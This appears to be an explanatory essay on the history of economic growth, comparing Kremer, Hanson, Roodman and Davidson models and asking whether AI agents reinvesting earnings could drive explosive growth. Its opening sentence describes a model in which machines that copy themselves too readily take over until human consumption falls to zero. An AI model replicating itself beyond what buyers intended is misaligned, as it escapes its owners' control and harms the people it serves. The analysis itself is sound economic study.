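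Over a longer period, investment could in principle replace almost all consumption. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. If buyers can't tell well-functioning machines from ones that copy themselves too readily, the second kind takes over, until all economic activity consists of AI producing more AI and human consumption falls to zero. Because new machines count as investment, GDP could keep growing throughout.

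## Has growth accelerated before, and which models fit the record?

Growth has accelerated before, and by far more than the tenfold rise that would make it explosive today. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year in recent decades. Around 1800 it grew by about 1 percent a year, and in the distant past, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, by less than 0.1 percent. According to Davidson, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

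The relevance of this record to an economy of AI agents depends on what caused the acceleration. If the growth rate rose because the economy got bigger, that was a feedback loop, and a similar one might work again. But growth may instead have jumped a few times for unrelated reasons, in which case the record shows only that jumps can happen.

### How historians estimate early output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so historians multiply the estimated number of people by an estimated average income.

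| Year | People (millions) | Income per person | GWP | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | $400 | $50 million | |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 billion | 0.0004% |
| 1 CE | 170 | $467 | $79 billion | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 billion | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 425 | $566 | $241 billion | 0.14% |
| 2019 | about 7,700 | about $9,600 | $73.6 trillion | 1.1% |

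The population figures up to 1500 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), which compiled them from earlier work. The figures for dates after 200 BCE rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology and anthropology. The oldest are little more than a guessed population density multiplied by an area. For example, the ecologist Edward Deevey estimated a million people in 300,000 BCE by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres.

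Incomes are harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated average world income for a few dates, starting with the year 1. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He also assumes that income rose in proportion to population between the dates with estimates.

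*Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (DeLong, 1998) instead estimates early incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and DeLong applies that relationship to earlier periods. Either method could produce large errors. Roodman uses a range of plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE and 25 percent for 1700. But growth has risen so much that errors of this size could not have created the whole trend.

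### More people, more ideas

For most of history, extra output went into feeding extra people. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, the population grew about a hundredfold, while income per person rose by only about 40 percent. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes thousands of years in which technology improved but living standards hardly rose, before they rose dramatically in less than two centuries.

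Kremer's model explains how growth could accelerate while people stayed poor. Output depends on technology, A, the number of people, p, and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × p^α

Income per person is then A × p^(α−1). Because α is below 1, adding people to the same land leaves less for each of them. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population grows when income per person is above some level m and shrinks when it is below. The population therefore settles where income equals m:

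p = (A / m)^(1/(1−α))

Here 1−α is land's share of output. If that share is a third, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so its growth rate is three times that of technology. Doubling technology lets the land support eight times as many people at the same income per person.

The rest of the model concerns where technology comes from. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them:

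growth rate of A = q × p

where q is the inventiveness of each person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

growth rate of p = (q / (1−α)) × p

A population twice the size grows at twice the rate, which is hyperbolic growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same curve to population figures, but without an economic explanation.

Kremer compared population growth with population size over a million years and found that each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points of extra growth per year. This relationship implies annual growth of 0.09 percent in the year 1 (the estimated rate is 0.06 percent), 0.47 percent in 1800 (estimated 0.58) and 1.6 percent in 1960 (estimated 2.0). If it had continued to hold after 1960, population would have become infinite in about 2023. Kremer didn't expect that, because people have fewer children once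 they become rich enough.

The loop can survive even if ideas get harder to find. With the fuller ideas production function, where λ measures the effect of adding researchers and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, population growth is proportional to

p^(λ − β × (1−α))

Growth accelerates if this exponent is above zero, which happens when the returns to research, λ/β, exceed land's share of output. If land's share is a third, any returns above a third are enough. The research loop alone would need returns above 1, but the threshold is lower here because better technology also increases the population, and more people do more research.

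If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, as estimated for the modern US economy, then with a land share of a third, the exponent is almost exactly zero and growth stays steady. But Kremer calls a third a generous estimate, and with a share of a tenth, the exponent is 0.69. His own estimates of the exponent from the population record range from 0.9 to 1.4, so for most of history, ideas don't seem to have become hard enough to find that growth stopped accelerating.

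### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer argues that if technology had sped up on its own, with population following rather than driving it, technology's growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not.

He also uses a natural experiment. Around the end of the last ice age, about 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster. By about 1500, when Europeans restored contact with the Americas, the regions looked like this:

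| Region | Land area in km² | People | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | about 680 | none | none |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and polished stone tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

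The order of the regions supports the model better than their actual densities do. For the model to match the Old World's density in 1500, population growth would have to respond to population size about six times as strongly as it does in Kremer's worldwide estimate. Even then, the model predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure. Land area could also matter for other reasons, since a larger region is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating. Still, if technology had accelerated for reasons unrelated to population, there would be no reason to expect the smallest populations to fall furthest behind.

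### A few sudden jumps

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides the record into periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. Each mode lasts a very long time before growth switches to a much faster exponential rate.

A new mode starts as a small part of the old economy. Suppose a new sector of size 1 doubles every 15 years, while the rest of the economy, of size 1,000, doubles every 900 years. Total growth starts at 0.08 percent a year. After 75 years the new sector is 3 percent of the economy, and total growth is 0.2 percent. After 150 years the sector is nearly half the economy, and total growth is a little over 2 percent. After 300 years it is almost the whole economy, which then grows at the new sector's constant rate of 4.7 percent a year.

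Hanson fitted modes like these to a version of DeLong's world output series that he extended back to two million BCE. His preferred fit has three modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier one for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
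| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140 times |

The last row looks odd, because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. It follows from the way he combines an old mode, x, with a new one, y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the two add up, as in the example above. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The fitted value is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour. It is 0.094 for the switch to industry, where improvements in farming and industry helped each other. In this version, the industrial transition was therefore still under way in 2000, and growth would keep rising. The fitted numbers imply world growth of about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, well above the actual rate.

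Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble an earlier one. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would become 67 million times as large in a year. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson says the record "weakly suggests" a transition within the next century to a mode with a doubling time measured in days.

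A different choice of modes allows a much less dramatic forecast. Hanson also tried a sum of four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, which fit the record almost as well. This splits the industrial revolution into two smaller accelerations, so past accelerations shortened the doubling time by factors ranging from about 4 to 270. The next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. At the slow end, the economy would grow 19 percent a year, which wouldn't be explosive.

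The timing is uncertain too. If the industrial mode multiplies output by as much as earlier modes did, the four-mode version puts its end in 1963, 2032 or 2066, or in 2162 if it lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains. Hanson's preferred version gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed by the time he revised the paper. He has nevertheless kept the general forecast. *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that within a century or so the economy will switch, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

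Hanson explains the jumps by proposing that some ways of growing work only once an economy is large or dense enough, or its technology is cheap enough. A larger economy may also produce more attempts to find a faster way of growing. In that case size still drives acceleration, but only at rare moments.

### A rise with shocks

Roodman returns to the idea that growth rises with the size of the economy and adds chance. In simplified form, his equation is

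growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

The first term is growth from reinvesting output, and the negative δ (delta) is the steady loss as things wear out or people forget them. B measures how strongly growth depends on size, as φ did in the earlier example where speed rises with output.

He justifies this form with a model in which output pays for more of every input, including people, skills, machines and technology. Steady growth almost never occurs in such an economy. Two simulations start with plentiful people and every other input at the same low level, 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy stays nearly still for a very long time and then grows explosively, even though ideas get harder to find. The second declines. To get steady growth, a modeller has to assume that some input grows at a constant rate regardless of output.

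Because small differences can matter this much, Roodman treats the actual past as one of many that could have happened. An epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would also delay everything that depends on the wheel. Chance also makes it possible for an economy never to take off. When Roodman fits the model to the whole record since a million BCE, it gives the economy at the start of that record a 97.8 percent chance of never exploding. When he starts in 10,000 BCE, that chance falls to about 1 in 6 billion.

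Including random shocks in the model also lets Roodman calculate a range of likely outcomes for each date, and therefore how unusual the actual outcome was. A curve fitted without shocks gives only one value for each date. Tests on simulated histories suggest that his method is more precise than the kind of regression Kremer used. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the regression.

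Roodman's preferred fit uses 36 estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, about one per decade after 1950. It puts B at 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from GWP in 2019, the fit gives a median singularity date of 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. Including the estimates from before 10,000 BCE moves the date to 2041, or to 2060 if he also uses yearly data after 1950. Making the estimates for early economies much larger or smaller, in line with their possible errors, moves the date by only three or four years.

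The preferred fit also gives a probability of about 10^−69 that the economy will never explode. That figure assumes the same equation will hold forever, so it doesn't justify near-certainty about the future economy, and Roodman doesn't claim that it does. He takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that something the model leaves out, such as limited natural resources, would start to matter. Output might still grow enormously, and he considers AI the most plausible cause.

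### How surprising is recent growth?

When Roodman runs his fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But when he compares each observation with the model's prediction from the previous one, the errors follow a pattern. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher in its predicted range, as growth during the industrial revolution exceeded the trend. Since 1960, each observation has been lower in its predicted range than the one before, because growth hasn't accelerated as the model predicts.

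Actual growth is now far below the hyperbolic path. On a smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 that ends in 2047, the growth rate is 1/(0.55 × years left), or about 6.5 percent in 2019 and 9 percent in 2026. Actual growth has been about 3 percent in recent decades. If growth started from 3 percent in 2019 and accelerated with the same exponent, the singularity would come around 2080. The median date of 2047 therefore depends on growth quickly catching up with the long-run trend.

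The predicted date has also moved later as new data have come in. With data only up to 2000, the median date from Roodman's preferred series is 2031. Adding 19 years of data moved it 16 years later. DeLong's series up to 2000 gives 2022, which has already passed.

The same model does worse when Roodman applies it to other series. For population, it puts the median singularity in 2175. For income per person, which was nearly flat for millennia and then rose sharply, the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE. He considers the model better suited to total output, since output can support more people and better technology, whereas income per person doesn't directly produce more of itself.

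### Where each model leads

Hanson's modes fit the record with an average error of 1.7 or 1.8 percent, depending on the version, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola. But each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so a closer fit is expected. A hyperbola captures the general rise with very few assumptions but makes the industrial revolution too gradual. Roodman's shocks allow for departures from the curve but don't explain their timing.

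The models agree more about the past than their different shapes suggest. In Hanson's preferred version, output grew almost 500-fold during the foraging mode, and the switch to farming then raised the growth rate about 250-fold. Output grew another 200-fold under farming before the switch to industry raised the growth rate about 140-fold. If a smooth curve replaced these steps, the growth rate would rise roughly in proportion to output to the power 0.9, which is between Roodman's 0.55 and the exponent of 1 in Kremer's simplest model.

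They differ much more about what would happen next if the pattern continued. In the table, growth starts at 3 percent a year, and the two smooth paths leave out shocks. Kremer's rule is about population, but it also applies to output if income per person is constant, as his simplest model assumes.

| Pattern | Time for growth to rise from 3 to 30 percent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Growth proportional to size (Kremer) | 30 years | Infinite output about 3 years later |
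| Growth proportional to size to the power 0.55 (Roodman) | 55 years | Infinite output about 6 years later |
| Jump to a new mode (Hanson) | Under 5 years | Constant growth, doubling every month or faster |

Shocks would make Roodman's path less regular, and growth could stall for decades or get ahead of the trend. Output could also crash. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and output starts to explode but then collapses to zero.

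Hanson's jump would end in a constant growth rate, so it would not be a self-sustaining acceleration unless more jumps followed. Roodman points out that an endless series of jumps would also produce a singularity. If each mode lasted about as many doublings as the one before but grew a hundred times faster, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an infinite series but reasonable to ask whether there will be one more jump.

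The models also imply different warning signs. On a smooth path, GWP growth would rise noticeably for decades before it became explosive. Before a jump, GWP growth might barely change, but a small part of the economy would already be growing at close to the new rate. Hanson's possible example is science, where the number of journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750, while world output took around a century to double. A fast-growing AI sector could be a similar sign, but most fast-growing sectors have slowed once the size of the whole economy began to limit them.

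## Why did the acceleration stop, and how far can the long-run models be trusted?

Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because families became smaller. While food was scarce, extra output fed extra people, so labour could be accumulated, as machines can. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change economists call the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated, but it no longer produced more workers.

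### How the loop broke

Output could still pay for machines and research. Davidson argues that without a growing supply of labour, these aren't enough to make growth accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. Instead, the number of researchers kept rising, the extra difficulty absorbed the extra effort, and growth stayed roughly constant. He divides the record into two periods and adds a hypothetical third:

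| Period | What extra output leads to | Does labour grow with output? | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people | Yes | Accelerates |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people | No | Roughly constant |
| If AI can do all human work | More AI systems | Yes | Would accelerate |

The 1880 date fits the richest countries better than the world as a whole. World population growth kept rising until 1963, because death rates fell in many other countries while birth rates stayed high.

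A rival explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, and that growth would have stopped accelerating even if families had stayed large. Davidson thinks this is less likely. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas becoming harder to find at the rate they actually did. In Kremer's model, though, this holds only if land's share of output is below about a third.

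The steady growth since then is hard to explain. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is steady only if β is exactly zero, and Davidson finds that many other models need a similar coincidence. He thinks it about 75 percent likely that growth was steady because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew at a steady rate.

If so, economic growth should slow as population growth slows. The UN (2024) expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A century and a half of 2 percent growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay at 2 percent. Davidson considers a slowdown the most likely outcome without advanced AI.

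### Could AI labour restore the link?

Davidson imagines robots that can do everything a human worker can, for less money. Extra output could then be used to build more robots, which would increase the supply of labour. Growth accelerated the last time more output led to more labour, so he expects it to accelerate again with such robots.

This inference requires AI to substitute for people in nearly all work, including research and the physical work of putting new technology to use. If some essential jobs still needed people, output couldn't buy more of the labour they required. In many of the models, the substitution doesn't have to be perfect, as long as some quantity of machines, perhaps a very large one, could replace any worker. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automation also has to keep spreading to new tasks, because automating a fixed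 set of tasks raises growth only temporarily.

In 2021, Davidson put the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30 percent. If that happened, he put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third, which makes the overall chance more than 10 percent. The first estimate has to change as AI improves. The second depends mostly on economics, and the historical parallel supports it only if AI labour would be as general as human labour.

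### The singularity due on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a forecast in the journal *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

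Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The curve fitted the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and would grow faster. They joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

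The exact day was also a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, according to Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

On a hyperbola like this one, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. The population should therefore have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Instead, population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in 1963 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*) and has since more than halved.

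| Year | Growth rate on the 1960 curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.6% | over 2% |
| 2020 | about 15% | under 1% |
| Mid-2026 | about 270% | 0.83% (projected) |

The last figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections and puts the population in July 2026 at 8.3 billion. The curve gives about 480 billion for the same date. The forecast fails even with its margin of error, because a singularity in 2032, the late end of the range, would require population to be growing by about 17 percent a year already.

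For decades the forecast looked good. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve predicted population better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population began to fall behind it only around 1993. By then the growth rate had been falling for thirty years, although the forecast required it to rise. The population's size stayed close to the prediction for so long because it had started out above the curve and was still growing quickly.

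A close fit to two thousand years of data therefore did not show that the pattern was about to end. Neither did the margin of error, which measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation continued to hold. Data on birth rates might have indicated the change, since birth rates in the richest countries had begun to fall about eighty years before the forecast, but a curve fitted to the world total couldn't show that.

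The earlier feedback loop could still have been real despite the failure. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, as we would expect from Davidson's account. But he and the economists he draws on already knew about the demographic transition when they built it into their explanations, so the match isn't an independent test of those explanations.

### How good is the ancient evidence?

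In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that growth was hyperbolic even before the twentieth century. He agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

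A modest error in an ancient population estimate can make a slowdown look like acceleration. In Kremer's figures, world population grows by 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.06 percent a year from then until 1500. If 255 million people were alive in the year 1 instead of 170 million, the first rate would barely change but the second would fall to 0.03 percent, so growth would have slowed slightly. An error of that size, a factor of 1.5, is entirely possible for the ancient world.

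DeLong and Roodman both used population to fill in missing incomes in their estimates of ancient output, so when output and population rise together in their GWP series, that partly reflects their own assumptions.

Garfinkel also examined archaeological data, including studies that estimate population roughly from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. A smooth hyperbola fits the better-grounded datasets slightly worse than the alternatives do. He thinks a one-off transition around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola does. A series of separate exponential modes, like Hanson's, is the neatest alternative, but he suspects that growth within each era was too messy for any simple curve.

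In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He argues that dropping them removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration but leaves the broader pattern. Growth was faster after 10,000 BCE than before, and it accelerated again after 1500, when the data are better. He doesn't trust the radiocarbon counts either, because changes in how people live affect what they leave behind.

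The data since 1500 don't settle the matter, because a single transition spread over several centuries would also make growth rise throughout that period. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, objects that much of the critique tests whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy. Growth would still have been heading for a singularity even if it rose less than proportionally, as in Roodman's own estimate. But he accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. He also concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may be no more informative than an ordinary argument.

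Garfinkel's critique therefore weakens the case for a smooth curve more than the case for another acceleration. Davidson points out that anyone who thinks growth rose in steps needs a reason to rule out another step. But without a smooth curve, there is no trend to extrapolate to predict when another acceleration would happen.

### Why didn't computers speed up growth?

Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30 percent a year for decades, and computers help with both production and research. If better technology easily made growth accelerate, growth should have accelerated during the digital revolution.

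The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected growth to accelerate. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, looks back at a January 2001 essay in which he argued that the US economy could soon grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

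Kurzweil later argued that GDP misses most of the value of free digital services. From the time Americans spent on social media in 2019, he estimated that it was worth over $1 trillion a year to them, though it earned only about $36 billion in advertising revenue. Even if he is right, that value was only about 5 percent of US GDP that year. If all of it had appeared over fifteen years, counting it would have raised annual growth by about a third of a percentage point.

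Davidson's reply is more convincing. Computers automated some tasks and left people to do the rest, so labour remained an input that couldn't be increased by reinvesting output. The models in which full automation makes growth explode don't predict an explosion from partial automation. The digital era is therefore consistent with his theory, but it also shows that full automation is a demanding condition, since decades of extraordinary progress in computing didn't meet it.

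### Benjamin Jones's review

Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the automation model, reviewed Davidson's report in 2021. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he praises the report's balance but considers 30 percent growth very unlikely.

He first objects to the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. The multiple depends on the starting point. Growth rose tenfold if it began at 0.3 percent, a hundredfold if it began at 0.03 percent, and infinitely if it began at zero. In each case it rose by about 3 percentage points, and he thinks history has shown only that a rise of that size is possible. Growth has never risen by anything like 30 points.

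Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent. The largest increase up to then had been about 0.3 percentage points, and an economy that doubled in 25 years would have seemed absurd. This is a good answer to the claim that 30 percent growth is impossible because it is unprecedented. It is a much weaker reason to expect such growth, since an economist who predicted another tenfold rise in 1900 would so far have been wrong.

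Benjamin Jones also points out that with growth of 30 percent a year, income per person would become roughly a thousand times as large in 25 years, while average US income today is only about a hundred times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answers that much of humanity's past progress went into supporting more people instead of making each one richer, so income per person understates that progress. He estimates that ten years of 30 percent growth would take about as much technological progress as the last hundred years produced. Jones accepts part of this and finds a limited period of very fast growth, such as a decade, more plausible than growth that stays at 30 percent.

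They also disagree about how much would have to be rebuilt. Jones expects such growth to need new infrastructure and equipment on an enormous scale, and he expects the owners and workers who stood to lose to try to block it. Davidson suggests that AI could raise incomes without inventing a new kind of airplane. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while world income per person was about $10,000 when he wrote. Raising everyone to $1 million a year within 18 years would mean growth of about 30 percent a year.

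Jones replies that this is a different problem. Many poor countries don't use the technology that already exists, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and nobody has explained how AI would fix those. Davidson thinks part of the gap comes from a shortage of skills, which AI could supply. He also argues that if just one region let AI automate its economy, that region would either persuade others to follow or eventually dominate world output.

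Jones's main reason for doubt is that slow tasks would hold the economy back however good AI became at the others. More self-driving cars, for example, wouldn't make a journey any faster. This objection doesn't depend on the historical record, so better data about the distant past couldn't resolve it.

### What the record can support

Growth forecasts depend heavily on which part of the historical record they use. In a survey of economists that Davidson cites, every respondent thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. The survey had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century only. Roodman's model, fitted to twelve thousand years of data, predicts that explosive growth will begin in 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Like the margin of error in the 1960 forecast, that range assumes that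 the old feedback loop still works. The loop hasn't worked for people since the demographic transition, and AI labour hasn't yet replaced it.

Even a correct model might not give a useful date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the kind of hyperbolic growth that von Foerster predicted for population to AI software that speeds up AI research. In their model, improvements arrive at random, but more often as the software gets better. If the feedback is strong enough, a singularity is certain to happen, but on an uncertain date. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so a forecast that could be off by ten years when the singularity was expected in twenty could still be off by one year when it was expected in two. This holds even if the forecaster knows exactly how strong the feedback is, which nobody does for the real economy.

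History justifies taking another acceleration seriously. Growth rose enormously around the industrial revolution, and probably also after the spread of farming. The most plausible explanation for the long rise includes a feedback loop that AI could in principle restore. But throughout that time, output could add to the supply of labour only by supporting more people, so we can't infer from history how completely AI will replace human workers, or how quickly an economy could pay for more AI workers.

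## Can AI agents pay for more AI agents fast enough to lift growth?

Owners of AI agents can spend what the agents earn on more agents. How fast this reinvestment loop runs depends on the share of earnings that owners reinvest (s), the yearly earnings per dollar of agent capital (R), and the share of that capital that wears out each year (d). Agent capital means the chips, buildings, power equipment and robots that agents need, since copying the software costs almost nothing. Earnings are revenue minus electricity and other running costs. The stock of agent capital grows at a yearly rate of

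s × R − d

Suppose $100 of agent capital earns $100 in a year. If the owners reinvest $50 and $20 of equipment wears out, they end the year with $130 of capital. With s = 0.5, R = 1 and d = 0.2, then, the stock grows by 30 percent a year. The value of d is realistic, since chips last four to six years according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The value of R was chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. If R were 0.4, reinvestment would just replace worn-out equipment.

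Like the new sectors in Hanson's growth modes, agents would take time to lift GWP growth. If they started at 1 percent of output and their output grew by 30 percent a year while everything else grew by 2 percent, GWP growth would reach 16 percent after 19 years and 28 percent after 30.

### Steady, fading or accelerating

The formula gives a constant growth rate only if R stays constant as agents multiply. In the table, all three stocks start at 1 and initially grow by 30 percent a year, but they differ in how earnings per dollar change each time the stock doubles. The table holds technology fixed because research adds a separate feedback loop.

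| Years | R stays the same | R falls 13% with each doubling | R rises 15% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (growing 30%) | 1 (growing 30%) | 1 (growing 30%) |
| 5 | 4.5 (30%) | 3.3 (19%) | 7.5 (55%) |
| 10 | 20 (30%) | 7.5 (13%) | 806 (171%) |
| 20 | 403 (30%) | 20 (7%) | infinite since year 13 |
| Long run | no limit (30%) | 98 (0%) | |

(Owners reinvest continuously, so a 30 percent rate compounds to 35 percent over a full year.)

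In the middle column, growth stops when R falls to 0.4. A higher starting R would delay this but not prevent it. Growth accelerates only if each dollar of agent capital earns more as the stock gets larger.

### If machines can do all the work

R can stay constant if machines can do everything, because a second set of chips, factories and robots then produces as much as the first. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek review, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

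Y = A × K + B × L

Here, one unit of machinery produces A in a year and one person produces B. The number of people is fixed, so as machines multiply, they come to produce almost everything. Output growth approaches s × A − d, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions. This result is firmer than any they find for automating research alone. But the higher rate stays constant unless technology improves.

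Machines also need land and minerals, which owners can't manufacture. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of world income, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in that share. If it stayed at 5 percent, R would fall by only about 3 percent with each doubling of agent capital. Growth would take 34 years to fall from the same 30 percent to 15 percent, and by then the stock of agent capital would be about 1,250 times as large. With fixed technology, growth would still eventually fade, and could do so sooner if resources became harder to replace with machines.

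The stock of machines could grow exponentially even if teaching and nursing still needed people, as long as machines could do all the work of making more machines, from mining to chip production. Consumption would grow more slowly. In one version of the model, where machines have a weight of 0.3 in producing consumer goods, consumption grows 9 percent a year when the stock of machines grows 30 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek report little sign so far of explosive growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

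*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also finds that when only people can make AI, the gains from better AI level off once the rest of the economy has fully adopted it. When AI helps to make AI, output keeps rising, but so does wage inequality.

### If machines can do only part of it

Partial automation gives much less growth. The remaining tasks still need people, so each further agent adds less to output and R falls.

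The effect is large in the task model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which Trammell and Korinek use for this case. Suppose tasks are hard to substitute for each other, so that when one becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use only half a percent more of it relative to the other. Suppose also that humans and machines start out equally productive at the tasks they do, and that s, R and d have the same starting values as before.

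| Share of tasks that agents can do | Growth in agent capital before it stops | Growth in output before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 90% | 6.8-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 99% | 59-fold | 37-fold |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Agents that could do half of all tasks would raise output by about 40 percent and then stop adding to growth. Even if they could do 99 percent of tasks, reinvestment would raise output enormously but would not permanently raise its growth rate.

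### Train once, deploy many

A larger stock of chips could also make each chip more productive. A company can train an AI model once and then run any number of copies, so it can justify spending far more on training a model than anyone could on training one person. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that this "train-once-deploy-many" property gives AI increasing returns to scale.

Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, which should double output. The extra chips can also train a better model, which needs less computing power to do the same work. For example, developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, so that it takes little computing power to run. They can also use less computing power in training and more in running the model, by having a weaker model attempt each task several times and keeping the best attempt.

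Epoch AI writes the result as

output ∝ I × T^c

where I is the computing power that runs the model, T is the computing power that went into training it, and c measures how much running cost a company saves by training more. Epoch's estimate of c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a model with ten times the training needs only a tenth of the computing power to do the same work. A company that doubles both I and T therefore gets four times the output from twice the chips.

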